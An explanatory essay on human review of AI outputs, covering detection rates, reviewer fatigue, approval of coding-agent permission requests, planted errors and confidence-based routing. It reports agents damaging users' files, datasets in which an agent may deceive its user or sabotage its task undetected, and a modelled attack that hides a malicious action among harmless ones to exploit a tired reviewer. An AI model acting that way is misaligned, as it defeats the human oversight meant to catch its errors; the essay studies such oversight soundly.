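# Whether tools can increase how many AI outputs a person can reliably check

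## What it means to check an output reliably

When an AI system's output matters, organisations usually want a person to check it before anyone acts on it. This person, the *reviewer*, decides whether the output is acceptable. Outputs vary widely in size. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked single AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. A programmer reviews a code change. Someone supervising an *agent*, an AI system that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, may have to judge a whole completed run.

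Much of AI governance relies on human reviewers, as does current practice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which rely primarily on human evaluation.

Volume makes reliable checking difficult because an AI system can easily produce more output, while the reviewer's day stays the same length. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that once the volume of material persistently exceeds the capacity to review it, review becomes nominal, meaning that approvals continue but scrutiny stops. Checking also takes up some of the time AI saves. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), 46% of the scientists who reported saving time with AI spent more than a quarter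 of that time checking its outputs.

This is why there is interest in tools that would let one reviewer check more outputs without missing more errors. It is harder than it sounds to establish whether a given tool does that, and the reasons are clearest in a setting where the numbers are known.

### Four minutes per case

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County has the same kind of review problem, with paperwork from debt buyers instead of AI outputs. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant never responds, the company can ask for a *default judgment*, a ruling in a case the defendant hasn't contested. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases there, so if a filing has a defect, a court employee is probably the only person who could notice it.

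*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court routes as many as 30,000 such requests a year to its staff. Research attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify over a dozen requirements, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment, whether a sworn declaration supports that date, and whether the plaintiff filed within four years of it. The team estimated the four minutes from the weekly caseload and the attorney-hours set aside for it. A case in the team's sample runs to about 55 pages, which leaves a little over four seconds a page. Law students whom the team had trained to apply written guidelines took 14.1 minutes per case. For 30,000 cases a year, the work would take about 7,000 hours at the students' pace, compared with 2,000 hours at four minutes per case.

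The team then audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment. In 4%, the team found major defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim past the statute of limitations. In 10%, the amount should have been lower, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before judgment. The court rarely rejected requests. In a sample of 92, it rejected none on the requirements that the team audited, although 6 had major defects.

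### The terms

A reviewer can err by passing a faulty output or by rejecting a correct one. The *detection rate* is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer catches. If ten files in a pile are faulty and the attorney spots seven, her detection rate is 70%. A *false alarm* is a correct output that the reviewer, or a tool, marks as faulty. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task in this sense, and says the reviewer must both have access to the cue in time and notice it. An attorney can miss a wrong date on page 40 because she never reached that page, or because she read it and didn't notice the error. A tool that fixes one of these problems may not help with the other.

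Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor substitute for the two rates. If 5% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 95% of the time but detects no faults. A reviewer can also have an excellent detection rate and still be close to useless, because it rejects most correct outputs too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI models as reviewers and gave them recommendations containing *planted errors*, which experimenters insert to measure the detection rate. The five models together caught over 99% of the planted errors. But as the accompanying accounts of how the recommendations were reached became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

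An *escaped error* is a faulty output that somebody accepts or that goes through by default, whether or not a person looked at it. The defective judgments in Los Angeles are escaped errors whether the attorney overlooked the defect or never opened the file, because the harm to a debtor whose wages are garnished is the same either way.

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output or advice when it is wrong and the reviewer would have done better without it. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half count every wrong final answer that agrees with wrong advice. Most of the others follow Schemmer and colleagues (2023), who proposed counting only people who had the right answer and then gave it up. The stricter count is more useful for judging a tool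 because it isolates the harm the tool did, leaving out people who would have missed the error anyway.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a person who agrees with an AI may have reached the same conclusion alone. To find out whether the advice influenced the person, experimenters have to record the person's answer before showing the advice, or compare with a group that never sees any. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) recorded teams' answers to quiz-style questions before showing them AI advice, and found that wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. When several AIs agreed on the same wrong answer, the rate rose above 10%.

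*Reliable capacity* is the number of outputs one reviewer can cover per hour while the share of escaped errors stays under a stated limit. The definition includes the limit because a reviewer could otherwise maximise capacity by approving outputs as fast as possible.

### Counting the errors that get through

The number of escaped errors follows from three quantities. Let *q* be the share of outputs that are faulty, *c* the share that a person reviews, and *d* the detection rate. Then:

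escaped errors per 1,000 outputs = 1,000 × *q* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

Out of 1,000 outputs, 1,000 × *q* are faulty. A reviewer sees a fraction *c* of those and recognises a fraction *d* of the ones they see, so review removes a fraction *c* × *d* of the faulty outputs and the rest get through. This assumes that someone repairs or discards every faulty output the reviewer finds, and that reviewed outputs are as likely to be faulty as the others.

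Factories have long used a similar formula. O'Reilly's *Average Outgoing Quality*, an extract from an operations management textbook, gives the expected proportion of defects that an inspection plan lets pass when inspectors examine a sample from each lot. If the factory accepts every lot, that expression reduces to *q* × (1 − *c*), which is the same formula with *d* set to 1, because the inspectors replace every defective item in the sample. For people reading AI outputs, *d* is well below 1, and most of the argument about tools is about how they affect it.

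Suppose 5% of outputs are faulty, and a reviewer spends 4 minutes on each output and recognises 70% of the faulty ones. She checks 15 outputs an hour, and 1.5% of the outputs she checks are faulty ones she misses. Tool A cuts the time to 3 minutes without changing her detection rate. Tool B cuts it to 2 minutes, but she then recognises only 50% of the faulty outputs. In the last column of the table, 30 outputs arrive every hour, and any she does not reach go out unreviewed.

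| Invented example, 5% of outputs faulty | Minutes per output | Outputs reviewed per hour | Detection rate | Escaped errors per 1,000, all outputs reviewed | Escaped errors per 1,000, 30 outputs arriving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 4 | 15 | 0.7 | 15 | 32.5 |
| Tool A | 3 | 20 | 0.7 | 15 | 26.7 |
| Tool B | 2 | 30 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 |

Tool A is a real gain because it lets the reviewer check a third more outputs with the same share of errors escaping. Whether Tool B raises reliable capacity depends on the limit the organisation sets for escaped errors. If the limit is 3%, B doubles the number of outputs she can reliably check. If it is 2%, B lets too many errors through, however fast it is. If it is 1%, she exceeds the limit with either tool or with none, and would need a detection rate above 0.8 or a system that makes fewer mistakes.

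The last column covers the case where outputs arrive faster than the reviewer can read them and go out regardless. Tool B then lets through slightly fewer errors than Tool A, because a shallow check of every output catches more errors than a careful check of two thirds of them. So a tool that makes each check less reliable can be the better choice for an overloaded reviewer, but only if nobody is willing to hold the unreviewed outputs until she can check them.

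The formula doesn't include false alarms, so a reviewer who rejects every output gets a perfect score of zero. It also doesn't account for severity, so the missing amendments in Los Angeles and the time-barred claims each count as one error. A limit on escaped errors therefore needs a false-alarm rate alongside it, and probably a separate, lower limit for serious errors.

### Three ways a tool can help

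A tool can reduce the time per output, as Tool A does. It can help the reviewer catch more errors in each output, which raises *d*. It can also reduce the number of outputs that need a person, either because an automatic test settles whether an output is correct or because a score, such as the AI's own confidence, picks out the doubtful ones. Using a score this way is called *routing*. Jain and colleagues test routing separately from help for the individual reviewer, which is useful because a tool can do well at one and badly at the other.

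When a tool routes outputs, *c* in the formula has to be the share of *faulty* outputs that reach the reviewer. Suppose (inventing numbers again) that a score sends her half of the outputs, and that this half contains 90% of the faulty ones. She works without any other tool, at 4 minutes each, so she covers 30 outputs an hour, 15 by reading them and 15 by relying on the score. Here *c* is 0.9, and 18.5 errors per 1,000 outputs escape. If the half were chosen at random, *c* would be 0.5 and 32.5 would escape, so the benefit depends entirely on how well the score separates faulty outputs from sound ones.

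The closest published measure to reliable capacity comes from *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Scale AI. It sets a reliability target, then measures how much human review an agent needs to meet it. The paper tests 16 AI systems on an audit of patient records with 750 cases. Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6% because its stated confidence better indicated which cases were worth reviewing. If every review takes equally long, one reviewer could cover about a third more cases from Sonnet 5 than from GPT-5.4.

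However, no clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review succeeds 90% of the time, and they point out that this assumption caps the whole system at 90%, whatever the agent can do. They also measure the burden as a share of cases, not in minutes. The comparison between the agents is informative, but the absolute figures depend on the assumed 90%, and reviewers in Los Angeles, at four minutes a case, caught far fewer than 90% of the most serious defects.

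### Reading an experiment

Most of the evidence on tools comes from experiments in which some people review with a tool and others without. The meaning of a finding such as "faster and more accurate" depends on a few details of the experiment's set-up.

The share of faulty items affects the detection rate, because people who rarely meet a target miss more of the targets they do meet. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average, and miss rates fell as cancerous cells became more common. These were medical images, not AI outputs, but the same concern applies to checking AI outputs. An experiment in which half of the items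 are faulty, a common and convenient design, may well overstate the detection rate in a workplace where 5% are. Having very few faulty items, however, makes the measured detection rate imprecise. When Worledge and colleagues tested an AI assistant for the Los Angeles reviews, one of the seven requirements had six defects in 204 reviews, so a single extra catch would have moved the detection rate by 17 percentage points.

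It also matters who did the reviewing. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. The Los Angeles test used law students who were new to the task, whereas court attorneys often have months of practice and have handled hundreds of cases. Time limits matter just as much. The students had up to 10 minutes per case, two and a half times what the attorneys get, and a tool may affect reviewers who have time to read the file differently from those who don't.

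Headlines most often omit how people did on the items where the AI was wrong. An AI that is right most of the time raises reviewers' average accuracy even if they have stopped thinking. In another invented case, the AI is right on 90% of items. With its help, reviewers go from 80% to 95% correct on those items, and from 70% to 40% on the other 10%. Their overall accuracy rises from 79% to 89.5%, but they now make mistakes on most of the items the AI gets wrong.

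## What limits a reviewer who works without tools

A tool for reviewers has to improve on what people can do without one. In two 2026 experiments, researchers planted errors in AI outputs, and people recognised a little under half of the errors. In a third, which used requests for permission to run a command, they caught about one in seven.

### Checks that could not have found the error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to build six small functions with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that in each round of three tasks it wrote one correct function, one with a *silent defect* (an error that triggers no failed test, crash or other visible warning), and one with a defect that made the supplied tests fail. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs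 and question the agent. Each function had to pass the supplied tests before they could submit it, and the researchers had warned them that those tests covered only basic functionality.

When the tests failed, a comment pointed to the problem and participants readily saw that the code was wrong. Without that signal, they detected about 45% of the defects and repaired 39% (28 of 71).

| What happened with the silent defects | Tasks |
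|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Ran further checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't realise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't repair it | 4 |
| Repaired it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Repaired it some other way | 2 |

Few participants skipped checking, but in 34 of the 43 failures, nothing the participant did produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In one task, a function had to add up a member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds too. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. A more thoughtful test with a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal it either, because the code handles cancellations correctly. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the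 defect, because the balance should be zero.

People who missed a defect usually felt sure of their work. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the function met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers to flag the outputs they felt unsure about would therefore have missed most of these failures. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they repaired rose from 28% to 51%. Their confidence hardly changed and they didn't check more often, but more of those who checked recognised the defect.

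Skill appeared to matter, though the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers repaired 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The type of defect mattered even more than skill. Nine of 12 people repaired the refund error, but only one of 12 repaired a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The 39% is an average over six defects that the researchers chose, so six others could have given a quite different figure. The tasks were also short, and one participant said they felt low-stakes. On the other hand, two thirds of the functions were faulty, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most programmers have at work.

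### Experts checking an AI judge

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a similar test on outputs that call for judgement. Their AI system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had shifted some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

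The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that Dong and colleagues analysed and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores, counting a score as flagged if an expert rated their agreement with it 1 or 2 out of 5. Detection rose with the size of the error, from 29% for a shift of two points to 41% for three and 55% for four, the largest shift the scale allows (a 1 turned into a 5 or the reverse).

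Some of this leniency may be reasonable. Before they saw the AI's scores, the experts agreed only moderately with one another, so a reviewer might accept a score two points from her own as a matter of taste. Dong and colleagues discarded planted errors on which the experts had no clear consensus. This reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

Experts who noticed an error often left their own score alone. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. This need not be inertia, because an expert who has already scored the video and thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to change her score. But her final score then doesn't show that she caught the error. If an organisation keeps only the reviewer's final decision, it loses the information that the AI made a mistake, and nobody corrects that mistake elsewhere.

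Reviewers were also limited by what they knew. One video on cell division put DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts, scoring on their own, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. More time or closer attention would not have helped that person much.

### Attention over a long watch

Neither experiment tests what hours of continuous checking do to a reviewer. Psychologists have studied that question since 1943, when Norman Mackworth tried to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

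Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers may lose *sensitivity*, the ability to tell a target from a non-target. Or they may keep that ability but adopt a stricter *criterion*, needing more evidence before they report anything, so that false alarms fall along with detections. Early experiments by Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate raise a third possibility, that the observer has stopped looking for a while. Telling a reviewer to report her doubts more freely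 could help if she has become too strict, but not if she has stopped reading.

The signals in the vigilance experiments were brief, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. A report or a code change also stays in view, so a reviewer whose mind wandered can reread it. The experiments therefore don't show that a person can review AI outputs for only half an hour. They apply more closely to a person who watches an agent work live and has to stop it at the right moment.

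### Rare errors and early stopping

Keeping a document in view doesn't protect the reviewer from the rare-target effect, which appeared earlier in the students who missed about half of the cancerous blood cells when these were rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target and varied how often one was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that these observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

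Later studies found the same pattern outside the laboratory. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, who slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans, half of which showed cancer, in one session. They missed 12% of the cancers, while radiologists in the normal workflow had missed 30% of the same cancers. The gap was wider in a mobile game in which players screen luggage. Players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but 27% of those in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

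Reviewers miss faults partly because they trade accuracy for speed. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong must decide when to stop looking, and the rarer faults are, the less likely she is to find one by looking for another minute. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people searching for rare targets looked at fewer objects, answered "nothing there" sooner and became less willing to report a target. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also spent less time on the silent defects they didn't repair, averaging 5.8 minutes compared with 10.8 minutes on those they did, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repairs.

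Making people slow down won't necessarily fix the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which a forced delay before answering failed to eliminate the rare-target effect. Showing people which parts of the image they hadn't yet looked at didn't help either. Mind wandering may explain part of this. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attribute most misses of rare targets to it, and a compulsory pause is unlikely to cure it. Quick reviewers aren't necessarily careless, either. In one older vigilance experiment, people detected the most and raised the fewest false alarms in the periods when they also responded fastest to a separate light signal, because they were more alert.

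As AI systems improve, they make fewer errors, but a reviewer may therefore miss a larger share of those errors. The formula for escaped errors in the previous section treats the share of faulty outputs, *q*, and the detection rate, *d*, as independent, but if the rare-target effect carries over to AI outputs, *d* falls as *q* does. The figures from Wolfe and colleagues can illustrate this. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong half the time. At a 7% miss rate, she catches 465 of the 500 errors, and 35 escape. If the AI is instead wrong 1% of the time and she misses 30% of the errors, she catches 7 of the 10, and 3 escape.

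The better AI is still preferable, because far fewer errors get past her overall. But each error it does make is over four times as likely to get past her, and she now reads about 143 outputs for every error she catches, up from about two with the worse one. At four minutes per output, that is nine and a half hours of reading per catch, so her attention might drift, or her employer might begin to question the expense.

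The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. If developers first remove the mistakes that crash a program or look absurd on the page, those left will resemble the refund error more than the failed test. The results by error size in *EduPanel* suggest that people would catch a smaller share of these even if they were no rarer. It is hard to estimate the combined effect of rarity and subtlety for text or code, because most of the evidence on rarity comes from people searching images for a known kind of target, and a reviewer of AI outputs often doesn't know what the error will look like.

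### Approving the same request all day

Coding agents create an extreme version of this situation. An agent may ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and nearly all of these requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. That approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe.

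Anthropic's experiment is more informative. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to support its decision to replace most requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than people at work. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 or more requests may have been quicker to approve from the start.

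The decline is usually called *approval fatigue*, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, offers habit and the need to keep work moving as other explanations for frequent approvals. The requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Users can read the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which may be why they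 reject 39% of them but only 3% of individual requests.

If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, then asking more often could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this idea out in a model. An automated guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. The probability that the person judges the *n*th request correctly is

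reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the number of requests she can handle before she tires. Up to *C* she makes no mistakes. After that her reliability drops by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. If *C* is 25, she is right half the time at the 50th request and reaches the floor at the 65th.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. With *C* at 25, the guard did best when it sent 64% of the actions to the person. At that share, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when it sent everything. With *C* at 50, the best share was 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when it sent everything. In the same model, an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding a malicious action behind dozens of harmless ones, so that it reaches a tired reviewer.

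No person took part in Turan's study. He chose the fatigue curve, and he says that his main result, that the best amount of review is less than full review, follows from that choice. His set of actions is also unusual, because he labels about two thirds of them dangerous. Results from Anthropic's tests suggest that the curve starts far too high, since the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, when the model's reviewer makes no mistakes. If real users resemble these testers, sending them fewer requests would prevent some of the later decline, but they would still approve most dangerous commands.

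The paper also tests whether reviewers agree on which actions are risky. Three AI models, instructed to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person, labelled the 125 actions. Their agreement came to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Because the reviewers were models playing assigned roles, the kappa is weak evidence of how much people disagree. But where reviewers do differ about what counts as a fault, a detection rate depends on whose labels the experimenter uses.

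Experienced users seem to respond to so many approval requests by changing how they supervise. According to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupt the agent more often. That could be a sensible way to use limited attention, provided they are watching when something goes wrong.

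### Planting errors on purpose

If people miss faults because faults are rare, one remedy is to make faults more common. Airports do something like this with *threat image projection*, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. When a screener reports one of these threats, she learns at once that it was planted. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require the method, and that airports also use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats. Its established uses are training and monitoring. The best evidence on whether it also helps screeners find real threats comes from laboratories.

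Wolfe and several colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the rare-target effect, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback increased detection. These bursts also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues got a cleaner result by scattering the planted targets through the work. Students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, and 10% of 250 real trials contained a T. In one condition, the experimenters mixed in 50 more trials that always contained a T, each followed by feedback, which raised the overall share of trials with a T to 25%. Detection in the real trials improved, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In another experiment, people searched for either a T or an O, and detection improved more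 for the letter that appeared more often among the planted targets. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that detection improved because the planted targets drew people's eyes towards items that looked like them. People didn't inspect more items. Feedback alone didn't account for the benefit, so the researchers attribute it to the impression that targets are common.

Planted errors would probably have to resemble the errors the AI really makes. This is a serious restriction, because an organisation that knew exactly what those errors looked like could often write a test for them. A reviewer who regularly meets invented citations may get better at spotting them but no better at noticing a refund that the code ignores. Even airports have trouble making planted threats realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that the threats projected into X-ray images sometimes look artificial,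 for instance because of visible flaws in the image, and a screener may learn to spot the flaw instead of the weapon.

*Looks Fine to Me* hints that an obvious fault can make reviewers more attentive in general, though perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failed tests, participants repaired 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they repaired 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, planted errors would have to be frequent to work, and each one takes time to check. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, one trial in six was planted. At that rate, a reviewer who checks 15 outputs an hour would spend ten minutes of every hour on planted outputs.

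Planting the error in a real output, as airports do with bags when they test screeners, wastes much less of the reviewer's time because she still reviews the rest of that output. Someone then has to remove the error before anyone uses the output, even if she misses it.

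## Sending only the doubtful outputs to a person

Routing uses a score to pick out outputs that are probably fine and releases them unread, as some software teams do when they approve low-risk code changes automatically. If the score is any good, the reviewer reads less and a larger share of what she reads is faulty, which should make her less prone to the rare-target effect. Planting errors also raises that share, but does so by adding faulty outputs to her pile. With routing, however careful she is, she can't catch a faulty output that the score marks as probably fine, because she never sees it.

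### From repeated answers to a confidence score

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and built an AI rater to judge whether each sentence was accurate. The output that needs checking is therefore the rater's verdict. An error is a wrong verdict, which can mean passing a false sentence or rejecting a true one. Their routing works in four steps:

1. The rater examines the same sentence 50 times. Each time it splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence and gives a verdict on the whole sentence.
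2. A program discards attempts in the wrong format. The most frequent verdict among the rest becomes the rater's answer.
3. The share of those attempts that gave this verdict becomes the rater's confidence. If 40 out of 50 agree, the confidence is 0.8.
4. The team sets a threshold, here 0.62. Above it, the rater's answer stands. At or below it, people judge the sentence and their answer replaces the rater's.

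Agreement is a reasonable stand-in for confidence because a rater with clear evidence tends to reach the same verdict every time, while a guessing rater's verdicts vary. But a mistake that the rater makes 50 times out of 50 still gets a confidence of 1, because agreement only measures consistency.

The people were crowd workers who researched the sentences online without help from the AI rater. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority decided. In this first wave of the study, the AI rater alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. Routing sent 280 sentences to people and was right on 89.3% overall. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

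| Rater's confidence | Sentences | Rater wrong | Human majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 111 (39.5%) | 80 (28.7%) |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 125 (7.6%) | 292 (18%) |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 236 (12.3%) | 372 (19.4%) |

Routing takes the people's answers from the top row and the rater's from the middle one, which leaves 205 errors instead of 236. In general:

gain in accuracy = share sent to people × (people's accuracy on that share − AI's accuracy on it)

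Here that is 14.6% × (71.3% − 60.5%), or 1.6 percentage points. People can be worse than the AI overall and still improve the results if they are better on the outputs they receive.

The team chose a threshold of 0.62 because combined accuracy was among the highest there, then reported accuracy on the same sentences it had used to choose the threshold. This inflates the result, though probably not by much, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the rater alone. The same threshold gave 90.3% accuracy in a later wave, when the raters had more practice.

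### What one reviewer can cover

The procedure settled 1,918 sentences and people rated 280, a ratio of 6.9 to one. The gain in capacity is at most 6.9 times, because doubtful sentences may take longer to rate. Raters completed 25.2 sentences an hour in the first wave, when they worked on the whole set, and 14.2 in the second, when they worked only on the 611 sentences with a confidence of 0.75 or less. If the slower pace applies to the 280, an hour of rating settles about 97 sentences, compared with 25 without routing, and the gain falls to 3.9 times. However, people in nine of the ten groups in the second wave also had material from an AI assistant to read, which may have slowed them down.

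Five or six people rated each sentence so that a majority vote could be taken. This doesn't affect the ratio, because people would need the same number of votes per sentence without routing. The result also doesn't depend much on the vote. In the second wave, individual raters without assistance were right on 69.3% of the routed sentences, well above the AI rater's 60.5%.

Routing leaves 10.7% of the verdicts wrong, so whether it raises *reliable* capacity depends on the limit for errors. It is the only one of the three arrangements that meets a limit of 11%, and none meets a limit of 10%.

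Most of the remaining errors are in sentences that no person reviews. The confidence score flagged 111 of the rater's 236 errors for human review. The other 125 are among the 1,638 sentences it didn't flag, so 7.6% of the verdicts on those sentences are wrong. Even if reviewers made no mistakes, accuracy could not rise above 93.5%.

Sending people more sentences wouldn't solve this, because the human majority was wrong more than twice as often as the AI rater on the 1,638 sentences. Replacing the rater's verdicts with the majority's would add errors. Reducing the 125 would require a score that ranks errors better, or a way for people to build on the AI's verdict without replacing it.

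### A broader test with almost no gain

Routing may work unusually well for checking the facts in single sentences. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a project that Jain also directed, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on a much wider range of work. Their dataset has 1,886 items from nine collections, including questions about long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. They left out one collection of 300 items on which the AI, GPT-5-mini, was already 98.3% accurate in testing, which left 1,586. They used 40% of these to set the thresholds and the other 952 to test them.

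GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The team averaged the stated confidence over the answers that matched the majority, then adjusted it to fit the accuracy on the first 40% of items. On the test items, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, the human majority 49.9%, and the best routing method 69.3%. The routing method's gain over the AI alone was 0.4 points, or about four items. The study had an estimated 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it was far too small to distinguish the gain from zero.

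People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing could have added at most 8.9 percentage points. Routing by the score caught very few of those items, because wrong answers often came with as much confidence as right ones.

Confidence scores did worst on the deception transcripts, where all 39 ways of computing confidence that Xu and colleagues tried had an AUROC close to 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so perfect separation gives 1 and a coin toss gives 0.5. In one set of these transcripts, where an agent may be sabotaging its own task, the AI was wrong about 40% of the time while its confidence stayed high. Adjusting the scores can't fix this. If the AI is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, an adjustment can change the 90 to 60, but it does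 so for right and wrong answers alike.

Confidence was somewhat informative on the eight remaining collections, where the best AUROC was 0.81 across 191 items. Part of that score may only reflect the AI's lower confidence on the harder collections, which doesn't help a router choose between two items from the same collection.

People also lacked the advantage over the AI that made routing work for Jain and colleagues. On the 122 test items from the low-confidence part of each collection, individuals working alone were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. The participants were lay people, and several collections call for specialist knowledge, so experts might have done better. Without such experts, even a router that correctly identifies doubtful answers would send them to people who are no more accurate than the AI.

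Xu and colleagues tested two forms of help on these items. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI's. The gain was 17.4 points on items the AI got right and 5.3 points on items it got wrong. The smaller gain could be due to chance, and people still adopted one of the AI's suggestions on 61% of the items it got wrong. The help mostly moved people towards the AI's answers, but sending doubtful outputs to a person works only if the person notices when those answers are wrong.

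The other form of help, *subtask delegation*, broke each question into smaller ones. The AI answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI assembled the final answer. On only 20 search questions that required several separate facts, this raised the accuracy of the human majority from 45% to 55%, compared with 30% for the AI alone. On the science questions, correct answers fell from six out of 12 to one out of 12.

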